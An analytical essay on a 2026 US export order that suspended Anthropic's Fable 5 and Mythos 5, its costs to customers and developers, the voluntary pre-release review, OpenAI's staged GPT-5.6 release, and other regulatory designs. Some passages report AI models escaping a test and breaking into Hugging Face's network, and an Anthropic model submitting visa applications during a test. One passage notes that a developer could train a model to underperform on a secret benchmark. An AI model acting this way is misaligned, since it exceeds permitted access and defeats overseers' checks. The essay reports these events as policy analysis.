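The security experts' letter of June 14, *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the order and to assess AI risks openly from then on. Its organizer, Alex Stamos, is a former Facebook security chief and now chief product officer of Corridor, SC Media reports. He and other signers work for security companies, so they know these tools well and benefit from having them.

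Five senators gave the broadest warning in an August 3 letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026). They argued that if developers, customers and allies can't predict when the government will restrict a model, "they will plan around that uncertainty." All five are Democrats (Washington Examiner, *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*, 2026), and an opposition party has reason to make the administration's policy look damaging. They also wanted Congress to write the rules for reviewing frontier models, which would give them more say.

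| Warning | Who gave it | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will delay new models. | Anthropic, the senators | Fewer or later releases after June |
| Customers will avoid American models or pay for backups. | The senators | Lost sales, or spending on second suppliers |
| Chinese and open-weight models will gain. | The senators | Customers who switch for reasons other than price or quality |
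| Defenders will lose tools. | The security experts | Slower repair of software flaws |
| Allies will look for other systems. | The senators | Governments that replace American models |

### How the risk of a suspension changes a customer's decision

A customer has to pay to integrate a model before knowing whether the government will suspend it. Suppose the customer spends 100 on integration and gets back 180, a gain of 80. If there is a 20% chance of a suspension that would cost the customer 150, the expected loss is 0.2 × 150 = 30, and the expected gain falls to 50.

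The company could also pay 20 to keep a second supplier ready. Switching would still be disruptive, and the second model might be worse, but the backup cuts the cost of a suspension from 150 to 30. The expected gain is then 80 − 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 54. This is more than 50, so the company hedges and keeps the American model as its main one.

| Chance of a suspension | Expected gain without a backup | Expected gain with a backup |
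|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 60 |
| 10% | 65 | 57 |
| 20% | 50 | 54 |
| 40% | 20 | 48 |
| 60% | −10 | 42 |

With these figures, the backup is worth buying once the chance of a suspension exceeds one in six. A company without a backup should give up the model only if that chance exceeds 53%, and a company with one has no reason to give it up. Because a backup makes it safe to stay, the prediction that customers will pay for backups competes with the prediction that they will leave.

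A customer might still prefer a rival that American officials cannot suspend. Suppose an open-weight model from China costs the same to integrate and carries no risk of suspension. The customer would choose it over the hedged American model if it returned more than 154. If the American model faced no threat of suspension, the Chinese model would have to return more than 180. The threat therefore leads the customer to choose a rival even when it is noticeably worse. In practice, Chinese models have their own risks, and the senators mention espionage, censorship and theft of intellectual property.

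These averages also don't account for company size. A bank can absorb a loss of 150, but a startup with 100 in reserve would go bankrupt. The startup might therefore buy the backup even if the chance of a suspension were only 5%.

The loss also depends on how long the suspension lasts, which nobody knew in June. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, put the median date for Fable 5's return at July 22. Its 80% range extended to January 31, 2027, and it gave a 15% chance that the model would still be unavailable in May 2027. If each day without the model costs the company in the example 2.5, a 60-day suspension costs 150 and a 20-day one costs 50. With a loss of 50, the expected gain without a backup is 70, and the backup isn't worth its price. A legal limit of about three weeks on such orders would therefore have saved this customer the cost of a second supplier.

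Finally, the company can wait. If it could learn within six months whether the government would suspend the model, it would integrate the model only if no suspension was coming, for an expected gain of 0.8 × 80 = 64 minus the cost of the delay. Waiting is better than hedging if the delay costs less than 10. But waiting only makes sense if the company can learn whether a suspension is coming, and Lutnick published no criteria that a customer could use to judge which model might be suspended next.

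### What customers did

Legion LegalTech, the small company that sued over the order, reported the most severe losses. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S.* quotes its complaint that each day of the directive "disrupts Legion's product, operations," and more. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports that Legion saw its ability to survive eroding daily. Legion probably did suffer, but Fable 5 had been public for only three days, a short time for a company to become dependent on it. Legion also planned to ask for an injunction, which courts usually grant only to a plaintiff who faces irreparable harm, so its lawyers had a strong incentive to emphasize the harm. The case ended before Legion had to prove its losses.

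Legion said it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex. That right couldn't keep the model running, because no supplier can promise to defy a government order. A contract can only determine who bears the cost. A customer could ask for a refund, the right to switch to another of the supplier's models at the same price, or the right to leave without a penalty. It could also ask the supplier to pass on any government warning, though Anthropic itself had less than a day's notice in June. For a startup in Legion's position, a refund of its fees would cover only a small part of its losses.

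Law firms advised customers to take precautions. Steptoe said they should avoid "letting anything critical ride on a single tool or model." It added that, in an extreme case, global firms might have to decide which lawyers and staff may use which tools by citizenship rather than role. Greenberg Traurig told developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check the nationality of AI users. This advice fits the example above, but it doesn't show how many clients followed it, and law firms earn money by helping with such precautions.

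The Defense Department, a large customer, did diversify. It said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026). The move shows that a big organization can spread its work over several suppliers fairly quickly, but because it resulted from the department's own dispute with Anthropic, it isn't evidence of how the order affected other customers.

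Anthropic's own disclosures are weaker evidence than they look, because its warning about lost revenue doesn't clearly apply to the June export order. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report on the prospectus, describes two separate disputes. Anthropic first described the President's February order that agencies stop using its models and the Defense Department's decision to name it a supply-chain risk, and warned of "material revenue losses" from "these events." It then described the June order and warned that similar actions could happen again and could do "significant reputational harm" among customers, partners and investors.

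In discussing its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic also told investors that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Customers might react to an export order in the same way, but Anthropic did not report that they had.

A prospectus is a poor place to look for measurements of damage. Companies routinely warn investors that policy changes could affect them, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes. If a company leaves out a risk that later materializes, shareholders may sue, so its lawyers list nearly everything that could go wrong.

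Revenue is a more direct test. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second, which implies about $11.6 billion for April to June. Fable 5 returned on July 1, so almost none of the shutdown fell in the third quarter, and the increase shows that customers bought far more even after they knew a shutdown could happen.

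Growth did slow, and Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry, calls the 45% disappointing by Anthropic's standards. He attributes it to unpopular Opus models, an impressive new OpenAI model called Astra, objections to how long Anthropic keeps Fable users' data, and possibly a summer lull. Distrust caused by the order could also have contributed, especially abroad, and a worldwide total can't rule that out. But the figures don't support the prediction that customers would abandon American models. The milder prediction that they would buy backups is plausible and consistent with the legal advice. It is also compatible with rising revenue, since a customer can pay for a second supplier without buying less from the first.

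### Whether developers held models back

Anthropic warned that all new deployments would halt if officials withdrew a model whenever someone found a narrow gap in its safeguards. Every model probably has such a gap, so no developer could keep a model on the market under that standard. The warning is sound as a criticism of the standard but was wrong as a forecast, because developers went on releasing models. By the autumn Mowshowitz was comparing Anthropic's Opus 5 with OpenAI's Astra, both newer than anything the two companies offered on June 12.

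The senators predicted only that developers "may delay deployment" or move resources away from frontier work. That is harder to test, because outsiders see only a release date, not whether a developer spent three extra weeks on safety tests for fear of a letter from Commerce. There is at least one case, since OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at first after talks with the government. Officials would also count a delay as a benefit if the developer used the time to repair a dangerous flaw.

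Competition gives developers a strong reason not to wait. If Mowshowitz is right about the third quarter, Anthropic lost ground within months because customers preferred a rival's newer model. He also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will slow its frontier work only as part of an industry-wide effort. A leading developer would therefore probably lose much more by waiting than the 10 that would make waiting worthwhile in the customer's example. A small developer with one product might be more cautious, because a single suspension could ruin it.

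Investors reacted mildly to the order. Oninvest tracked a contract on a cryptocurrency exchange that let people bet on Anthropic's value before its shares were listed. The contract's price fell by about 4% within minutes of the news, to $1,627, and later rose to about $1,711, higher than before the drop. Part of the rise came after an Anthropic executive said the restrictions might end within days. The market was small and speculative, so the recovery isn't strong evidence of how investors reacted.

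FutureSearch's estimates of Anthropic's value 90 days after its listing are more informative, because they separate the likely outcome from a bad one. During the suspension, its median estimate rose from $1.05 trillion to $1.09 trillion, which it attributed to SpaceX's successful listing. But its estimate for a bad outcome fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, partly because of the unresolved export order. If that is right, the order had little effect on the company's likely value but contributed to a drop of about a sixth in its value in a bad outcome. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune that anyone who bet on these companies should have expected the government to intervene. He may be right, but investors who expect intervention still can't tell when it will come or what will trigger it.

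### The Chinese laboratory whose shares doubled

As evidence that uncertainty helps China, the senators wrote that after the suspension "an entity-listed Chinese lab saw its stock price roughly double." They did not name the company, but the description fits Zhipu AI (Z.ai), which trades in Hong Kong and which BIS put on the Entity List in 2025.

When trading resumed on Monday, June 15, Zhipu's shares briefly rose 47.6%, and by midday they were up 28.35% at HK$1,408, according to *Anthropic旗舰模型遭美管制 智谱股价盘中暴涨47%* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial website 东方财富网. The report put the company's value at HK$627.7 billion, which implies it was worth about HK$489 billion on Friday, before the order. Its value passed HK$1 trillion on June 22, according to *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026), so it had slightly more than doubled in ten days.

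But Zhipu released a new model, GLM-5.2, at almost the same time. *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* (Chang, 2026) links the June 15 jump to the model's open release and its price. A subscription cost a tenth of what Anthropic charged for its premium plans. GLM-5.2 then reached second place on a public ranking of models for building web pages, behind Fable 5. The stock might well have risen after such a release even if Fable 5 had stayed online.

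The investment bank JPMorgan also raised its target price for Zhipu to HK$1,400 on June 15. On the same day it cut its target for MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer listed in Hong Kong, from HK$1,100 to HK$400. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic被禁，智谱却涨疯了* (2026), an article from the business site Huxiu, reports both changes and adds that by June 19 Zhipu had gained 91% since the shutdown and MiniMax only 25%. The gap suggests that most of Zhipu's gain came from factors specific to Zhipu, rather than from a general expectation that customers would switch from American models to Chinese ones, though JPMorgan's downgrade would have held MiniMax back.

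Li (2026), in *Z.ai's HK$1tn rally tests China AI boom*, asks whether the surge in Zhipu's shares reflected real technical progress or a "thin-float" fever, in which so few shares are available to trade that a modest number of eager buyers can raise the price sharply. The price was also climbing fast well before June 12. Dina (2026), in *Zhipu share sale*, put the whole rally at 2,000% by June 24, or 21 times the starting price. If the shares doubled after the order, they were already worth about ten times their starting price before it.

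The order probably helped Zhipu. On the web-page ranking, the only model above GLM-5.2 was one that nobody could use. Shen (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that the suspension had raised doubts about the reliability of American AI. Zhipu said its open release would meet business demand left by the departure of foreign models, according to *Anthropic模型下线引爆AI替代潮，智谱盘中一度涨超13%* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. Zhipu could hardly have built the model over one weekend, but it may have timed the release to the shutdown, so no one can tell from the share price how much each contributed.

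A share price also measures what investors expect, not which models customers use. Zhipu was gaining customers for other reasons. The same Chinese agency cites JPMorgan's finding that the company had doubled its API prices during 2026 and still sold more. Republican Senator Tom Cotton, who praised the administration's efforts in his own letter, argued that the United States should offer cheaper models because price may matter more than ability for many commercial uses. If he is right, Chinese models would gain customers even if American policy were predictable.

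Usage data could separate these explanations. Customers who moved to GLM-5.2 only because Fable 5 was unavailable would tend to return in July. Moves to GLM-5.2 because it was cheaper would have begun before June and continued at about the same rate. Customers who had lost faith in American suppliers would have moved in June and stayed away afterwards, and only this group would support the senators' prediction. Zhipu's share price can't show how large that group was.

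### Whether defenders lost tools

The security experts were right that defenders lost tools, since Glasswing's members were without Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Stamos thought the timing was terrible. "We are in a race right now to fix these bugs," he said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and he believed China was stockpiling vulnerabilities.

Katie Moussouris, who signed the letter, wrote on the website of her company, Luta Security, that restricting the models harmed defense without impeding attackers. She said the original Wassenaar text on intrusion software had threatened to do the same.

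It is less clear how much the loss slowed defenders' work. If other models could do similar things, as the letter's signers argued, defenders could have switched to them as easily as attackers. The signers could reply that law-abiding companies, unlike criminals, can't always use a Chinese model or change tools in a day. Two weeks without a better way to find flaws also makes little difference to a software team that already has more reported flaws than it can fix.

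The senators added an example from July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the network of Hugging Face, an AI platform. They wrote that Hugging Face had to investigate the attack with a Chinese model because an American model's refusals hindered the work. In this case a defender did choose a Chinese model, but because the American model's safeguards were too strict for the job, not because anyone had suspended it.

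The senators suggested that American laboratories were "overcorrecting" out of fear of the government. That may be partly true of Anthropic, whose new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one. But Axios reports that security workers were already joking about Fable 5's strict guardrails on the day it was released, three days before the order. Developers evidently had their own reasons for caution, and the senators gave no evidence that government pressure caused the refusals in the July case.

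### Allies and other foreign governments

The European Union gained an offer of access to Mythos in June and lost it within days, which gave allied governments a clear reason to want an alternative. Analysts in China immediately argued for one. The Chinese agency's report said that closed foreign models can never be fully dependable, and that running a domestic model on local machines had gone from a backup plan to a strategic necessity. A government in Paris or Seoul could reason the same way, but it could also choose an open-weight model instead of building one.

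The prediction about allies is still untested. Training a competitive model and building its data centers takes years, so six months is too short to see the result. European governments also worried about their dependence on American technology long before June 2026, so a new European program wouldn't by itself show that the order had caused it. A government cancelling a planned contract for an American model and citing the June order as the reason would be better evidence. Anthropic still expected to find customers abroad, since it opened an office in Seoul on June 17, while both models were offline.

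### A strict rule and an unpredictable one

Companies sometimes blame uncertainty for losses that a clear rule would also cause. Suppose a published rule forbids the company in the earlier example from offering the model to its foreign customers, and this lowers its return from 180 to 150. Its gain is then 50, the same as its expected gain with a 20% risk of suspension and no backup. But the company knows this before it spends anything, so it doesn't need a second supplier and gains nothing by waiting, and a startup doesn't risk sudden bankruptcy.

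However, no backup can restore the foreign sales that the clear rule forbids. A large company that can take the risk would slightly prefer the unpredictable rule, because hedging would give it 54, while the startup would prefer the clear rule. Unpredictability therefore hurts small developers and customers most, even if big companies complain about it more.

Clearer rules and better procedure would not remove the risk that strict controls help foreign competitors. American exporters feared losing sales to foreign rivals even under the exact encryption limits of the 1990s. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic similarly warned investors in its prospectus that tighter AI regulation in the West could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster.

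The June order was extremely strict but lasted only 18 days. Its lasting harm comes from Lutnick's power to do the same again without published criteria, and most of the senators' requests addressed that power. They accepted that the administration might have had real security concerns. They asked which standards it would use to impose and lift restrictions, how it would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, and how a company could submit evidence or appeal. Answers would help customers even if the risk turned out to be high. If the company in the example learned from published criteria that its risk was 10%, it could skip the backup and expect to gain 65. If it learned that the risk was 40%, it would know to buy the backup and could expect to gain 48, instead of 20 without it.

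## How the threat of an order shapes voluntary pre-release review

Ten days before Lutnick restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Developers may decline, but since June 12 they have had to consider that Commerce could respond with an export order that takes effect the same day.

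### The steps in Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, and gave federal agencies 60 days to set up the review. According to the order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process starts with a classified set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking. The agencies choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet it after consulting other officials. Only cyber abilities count, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be covered.

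A developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets that threshold. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners." The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that critical infrastructure operators can use the model to fix their systems before attackers get it.

Suppose a developer wants its partners to have a new model on October 1. It might ask about the threshold in August and give the government access on September 1, 30 days before the partners. The partners would then use the model for a few weeks before the public could. The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the 30 days end when the partner stage begins, so the public may wait longer. The lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence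 Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that a draft from May allowed 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted only 14.

Section 3(c) makes the review voluntary by providing that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Just Security argued that Trump could not have lawfully created such a requirement without a statute anyway, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. But Commerce did have a statute to cite on June 12, ECRA, and courts review its use of that law very narrowly.

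In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls the export order a "stark contradiction" of section 3(c) of the executive order. The export order contradicted the spirit of that clause more than its wording, because section 3(c) only denies that the executive order creates a new licensing power, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing powers intact.

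The order doesn't cover what happens if the government's testers find something dangerous. It doesn't let them block the release or require a fix. It also gives developers no enforceable rights, so a developer couldn't sue if officials took 60 days instead of 30. To stop a release, officials have to persuade the developer or use another power, and the June export order showed that they might use export controls.

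### What a refusal could cost

Kessler, the head of BIS, described the threat openly in July, when Representative Ami Bera asked him whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers who don't follow the route in the June executive order, and that companies now know this.

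His answer changes what a developer risks by declining. Suppose officials ask it to delay a launch by 13 days, and it expects that an export order would take the model offline for 19 days, as happened to Fable 5. If a day offline does as much harm as a day of delay, the developer should agree only if the chance of an order is above 13/19, or 68%. But a day offline is probably worse, because customers have already built products on the model. If it is three times as harmful, the threshold falls to 13/57, or 23%. If the developer also fears a 60-day shutdown, the threshold falls to about 7%. The threat can therefore work even when officials are unlikely to carry it out, and it works better because nobody knows how long an order would last.

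This assumes that a developer that agrees to review is safe from an order. Anthropic received one even though the government had tested Fable 5 before release and, according to a source in Dawn, approved it. The formal review did not exist yet, so Anthropic's case doesn't show how officials would treat a developer that completed it. But if a developer that agrees still faces a 10% chance of an order, compared with 30% for one that refuses, agreeing lowers the risk by only 20 percentage points, which is too little to justify the delay in the example with the 23% threshold. The government would get more cooperation if it promised not to restrict a reviewed model without new evidence.

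BIS also imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million the year before, according to *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler's (2026) written statement for the same hearing. These penalties were for breaking export rules. Declining a voluntary review breaks no rule, so a company that declines has reason to fear them only if an order follows.

A further export order against a model might never become public. People learned of the June 12 letter because they lost access to products they were using. A letter about a model still in testing would not disrupt any public product, and the developer might prefer to keep quiet while it negotiated. On June 18, the Office of Rep. Liccardo wrote to ask Commerce whether it had sent similar letters to other developers, but no written answer is publicly known. A lack of news about such orders is therefore weak evidence that Commerce has stopped using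 them.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was the first company to face such a request after June 12. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

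Neither office can license or forbid a release, but Lutnick can, at least in the way he did with Anthropic. He spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Wednesday. Axios' source says Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis* goes further, reporting that Lutnick warned the company not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies, even though it had already shared its plan for a limited release. Lutnick had signed the letter to Anthropic 12 days earlier, so Altman would think of export controls even if Lutnick didn't mention them.

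OpenAI released the model that Friday to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wrote that it did not think "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default," because the process kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and others. The company described the step as the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

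The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI announced late that night that it would release the model to the public on July 9. A White House official disputed the claim of approval in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

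The official was right that OpenAI did not legally need permission. But OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leadership, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). The company had waited 13 days for what it understood as permission.

It is harder to tell how much of this was due to the threat of an order. OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut off its models, so it was willing to cooperate without that example. Axios' source also said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities, not because it had become more heavy-handed. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. However, the earlier cooperation was previewing and testing the model. OpenAI agreed to hold the model back from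 the public only after the June 12 order, and said plainly that it would rather not have done so. The order probably influenced that decision, though OpenAI might also have agreed to a two-week delay to keep the goodwill of a government that is a large customer.

Altman spoke much more warmly afterwards. He described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that led to "many changes." He also called the government's technical abilities "impressive," according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). If the changes made the model safer, the delay benefited the public. But Altman will need the same officials' cooperation for his next model, so his praise is weaker evidence than the complaint he made while waiting. Software vendors in the 1990s kept quiet about encryption licensing for a similar reason.

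### The framework that the government kept secret

GPT-5.6 came out before the review had a settled procedure. In early August, the administration reportedly finished the framework Trump had ordered but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. The center also says that several senators wrote to ask for information about the framework. On September 9, a group of advocates asked Trump to release it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they welcomed the effort to make AI safe but argued that the framework had to be public and that officials should develop it openly.

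Trump told the agencies to design the framework with AI developers, so the largest developers have presumably seen at least part of it. The secrecy is worse for customers and for smaller companies about to cross the threshold for the first time. They can't find out how long a review usually takes, or whether a model they plan to build on has been through one.

Even before the framework was finished, the two large developers' experiences had confused others in the industry. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati, who broke the story of the GPT-5.6 request in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*, described growing confusion about what the government wanted to review. Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models the week GPT-5.6 reached the public. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders can't tell whether those models fell below the threshold or went through review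 quietly.

### The September accord and the December deadlines

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and board scrutiny. The commitments are voluntary, although Trump called them "morally binding," according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Basu (2026) is more skeptical, summarizing the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

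The accord had no dates at first. On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

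The auditors have no deadline, so a company could keep the promise by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, even if no one had examined a model by then.

These controls and the June order address different dangers. According to a White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post), the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." An export control can't prevent that kind of accident, so the accord is a useful addition if the companies carry it out.

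The threat of an export order applies less directly to the accord than to the review of hacking abilities. To send another letter like the one it sent Anthropic, Commerce would have to find a risk that foreign military intelligence could get the model, and missing a deadline to hire an auditor is not evidence of that risk. But a company that has broken a public promise to the President may still worry about how officials will respond the next time someone reports a jailbreak.

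In October the task force told companies to report and immediately fix any "rogue" behavior by their models, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force's leaders wrote that they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate repairs or "a failure to take responsibility." *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first official meeting, on October 15. Without new rules, officials who objected to a company's conduct would have to rely on its voluntary promises or on older powers such as ECRA.

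Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and a vice chair of the task force, is building a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches and jailbreaks. Warnings like Amazon's could then reach officials through a regular channel. The system would also report Anthropic's failures to a department that Anthropic has fought in court. The task force has 120 days from October 15, or until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. According to Open Magazine, the White House is also considering whether to make the accord binding.

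### Whether this is licensing in practice

Critics with quite different politics concluded that the government had, in effect, created a licensing system for AI models. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a June 26 commentary published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, argued that the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 confirmed what its author had said when Trump signed the order, that it really set up an involuntary approval system. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) also concluded from the request to OpenAI that the government had begun a policy for the whole industry rather than singling Anthropic out. The Center for American Progress later wrote that no single step created a licensing system, but that together the steps amounted to one.

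An ordinary licensing system, such as the one for new medicines, has features that can be checked one by one.

| Feature | Ordinary licensing | Review under Executive Order 14409 | An export order like the one in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to apply | The law says who needs a license before acting. | None | The company needs a license once the letter arrives. |
| Criteria | Published | A classified benchmark decides which models are covered. The order has no test for approving a release. | None published |
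| Deadline | Officials usually have a set time to decide. | Access lasts up to 30 days, but officials have no date for a decision. | None |
| Reasons | Officials explain a refusal. | Officials share their assessments "as appropriate." | The letter need not contain the evidence. |
| Appeal | To a higher official or a court | The order creates no enforceable rights. | Very narrow court review |

The secret framework may contain deadlines or a way to object that the executive order lacks. A developer could rely on them only as far as officials chose to honor them, because the order creates no rights.

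The critics are mostly right about the first row, at least for the few companies with models like Mythos. These companies have no legal duty to come forward, but Kessler told Congress what might happen if they don't, and OpenAI behaved as if it needed approval. In the other rows, the American arrangement differs from licensing because it lacks the protections applicants normally get, such as learning why an application failed and being able to try again. Transformer made a similar complaint about the June order, calling it "the worst version" of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact.

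"Licensing in practice" may be too strong for what came after July. The claim is based on two companies in one summer, before the framework existed, when officials were alarmed about one kind of ability. Developers have released many models since then, but a licensing office may also approve nearly everything it sees, so those releases don't show that the review is voluntary. A better test would be how Commerce responds when a developer declines the review and releases a model above the NSA's threshold. The review would be voluntary in practice if Commerce left the model alone, but a letter within days would prove the critics right.

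The Center for American Progress also warns that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" and refuse the other. It gives no evidence that this has happened, but the order does let officials help choose partners without publishing the list, so the danger is real. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, and wants Congress to write the rules for doing so.

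### The case for deciding model by model

Officials can point out that the public got GPT-5.6 after 13 days and Fable 5 after 19, both within the 30 days that the executive order allows for the first stage alone. In each case the company strengthened or changed something before the public had the model. A formal licensing office with published rules might have taken months to make its first decision, as BIS did with encryption and intrusion software.

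Flexibility is valuable when models improve this quickly. The NSA can add a harder task to its benchmark when a new model makes the old ones trivial, whereas BIS needed a new rule to change its compute threshold. Officials can also ask for a short delay for one model and nothing for another. Kessler seems to favor this approach. When a Republican member asked whether BIS needed closer attention to its policies rather than more money for enforcement, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security."

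There is also a good reason to keep the benchmark secret. A published list of the tasks that worry the NSA would show attackers which abilities to look for. A developer could use it to train a model to do badly on exactly those tasks, keeping it below the threshold but still dangerous.

The government could keep its tests secret and still publish who conducts a review, how long it lasts, what a developer receives in writing and whom the developer can ask to reconsider. It could also state whether completing the review protects a model from an export order unless new evidence appears, and developers would find a promise of that protection more useful than access to the benchmark.

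The quick results may not be repeatable either. Lutnick and Bessent dealt with both companies personally, and OpenAI was able to keep its experts in Washington throughout the talks. Cabinet secretaries can't negotiate every release if ten developers have models above the threshold, and a startup can't send its best engineers away for two weeks. Startups would depend on written procedures and deadlines much more than OpenAI did.

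## Other ways to restrict a dangerous model

Small developers could get written procedures and deadlines from a better export rule, or from a law that has nothing to do with exports. The main proposals of 2026 follow four designs:

- a published export control that defines dangerous abilities and exempts allies;
- an emergency export order with written findings, notice to Congress, an appeal and an expiry date;
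- a statute that lets a safety body block or recall a model for all users;
- duties on developers, enforced by penalties or lawsuits.

A hypothetical case makes these restrictions easier to compare. An American company has offered a model to the public for two months and runs it only on its own servers. On a Monday, a university laboratory reports that the model can guide people with no training through an attack that shuts down hospital networks. The laboratory has tried the same tasks on every other leading model, and none got a beginner past the first step. As far as anyone knows, nobody has carried out such an attack.

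### A published export control

BIS could publish a control list entry for every model with a specified ability, instead of writing to one company. Mayer Brown suggests using the temporary 0Y521 class for this, once officials know which technical parameters concern them. The entry might cover any model that lets most untrained testers complete a specified attack they can't complete without it. A developer could then run the test before release to find out whether it needed a license. It would have to repeat the test whenever someone found a new jailbreak, because the jailbreak may give users an ability that safeguards had blocked.

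BIS has exempted allies before. Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, about 18 countries, including Japan, Britain and South Korea, were essentially exempt from the limits on chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules*. A similar exemption for models would leave the hypothetical model available to an attacker in Britain.

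The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of how much exempting some countries would weaken a control. Suppose again that foreign users account for 60% of misuse and that 70% of them can't get around a control. Because nobody has a substitute for this model, a control on all foreign users would prevent 0.6 × 1 × 0.7 = 42% of the attacks. If a third of the foreign misuse comes from exempt countries, the control would prevent 0.4 × 1 × 0.7 = 28%.

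If an entry on the Commerce Control List already covered the model's dangerous ability, the license requirement would apply immediately. Otherwise BIS would have to write a new entry, which could take days or years. BIS would also need clear authority over remote use, such as the Remote Access Security Act would provide, because the hypothetical model never leaves the company's servers.

### Export rules in other countries

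An American export control is less effective if a foreign company can sell a similar model freely. Most advanced economies base their export lists on the Wassenaar Arrangement. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, has examined how the Wassenaar definitions apply to AI.

The Wassenaar definition of technology resembles the American one, so a trained model could count as technology. But the list controls technology only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled level of performance. Software is controlled if an entry names it, or if it was specially designed or modified for a listed item. A model trained to guide a particular missile might meet these tests. A general-purpose model that can also help a hacker probably would not. Software in the public domain or on general retail sale is usually exempt, and governments differ in how strictly they interpret these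 terms.

The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation turns the Wassenaar entries into a list that binds every member state, while national authorities decide on licenses. It has no general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule, so a German company can usually show controlled source code to an Indian engineer in Munich without a license. European governments can also control unlisted items through catch-all rules, which SIPRI says cover weapons of mass destruction and military uses in countries under an arms embargo. Neither category covers a criminal who wants to extort money from a hospital. These rules would probably not require anything of a European company that had built the hypothetical model.

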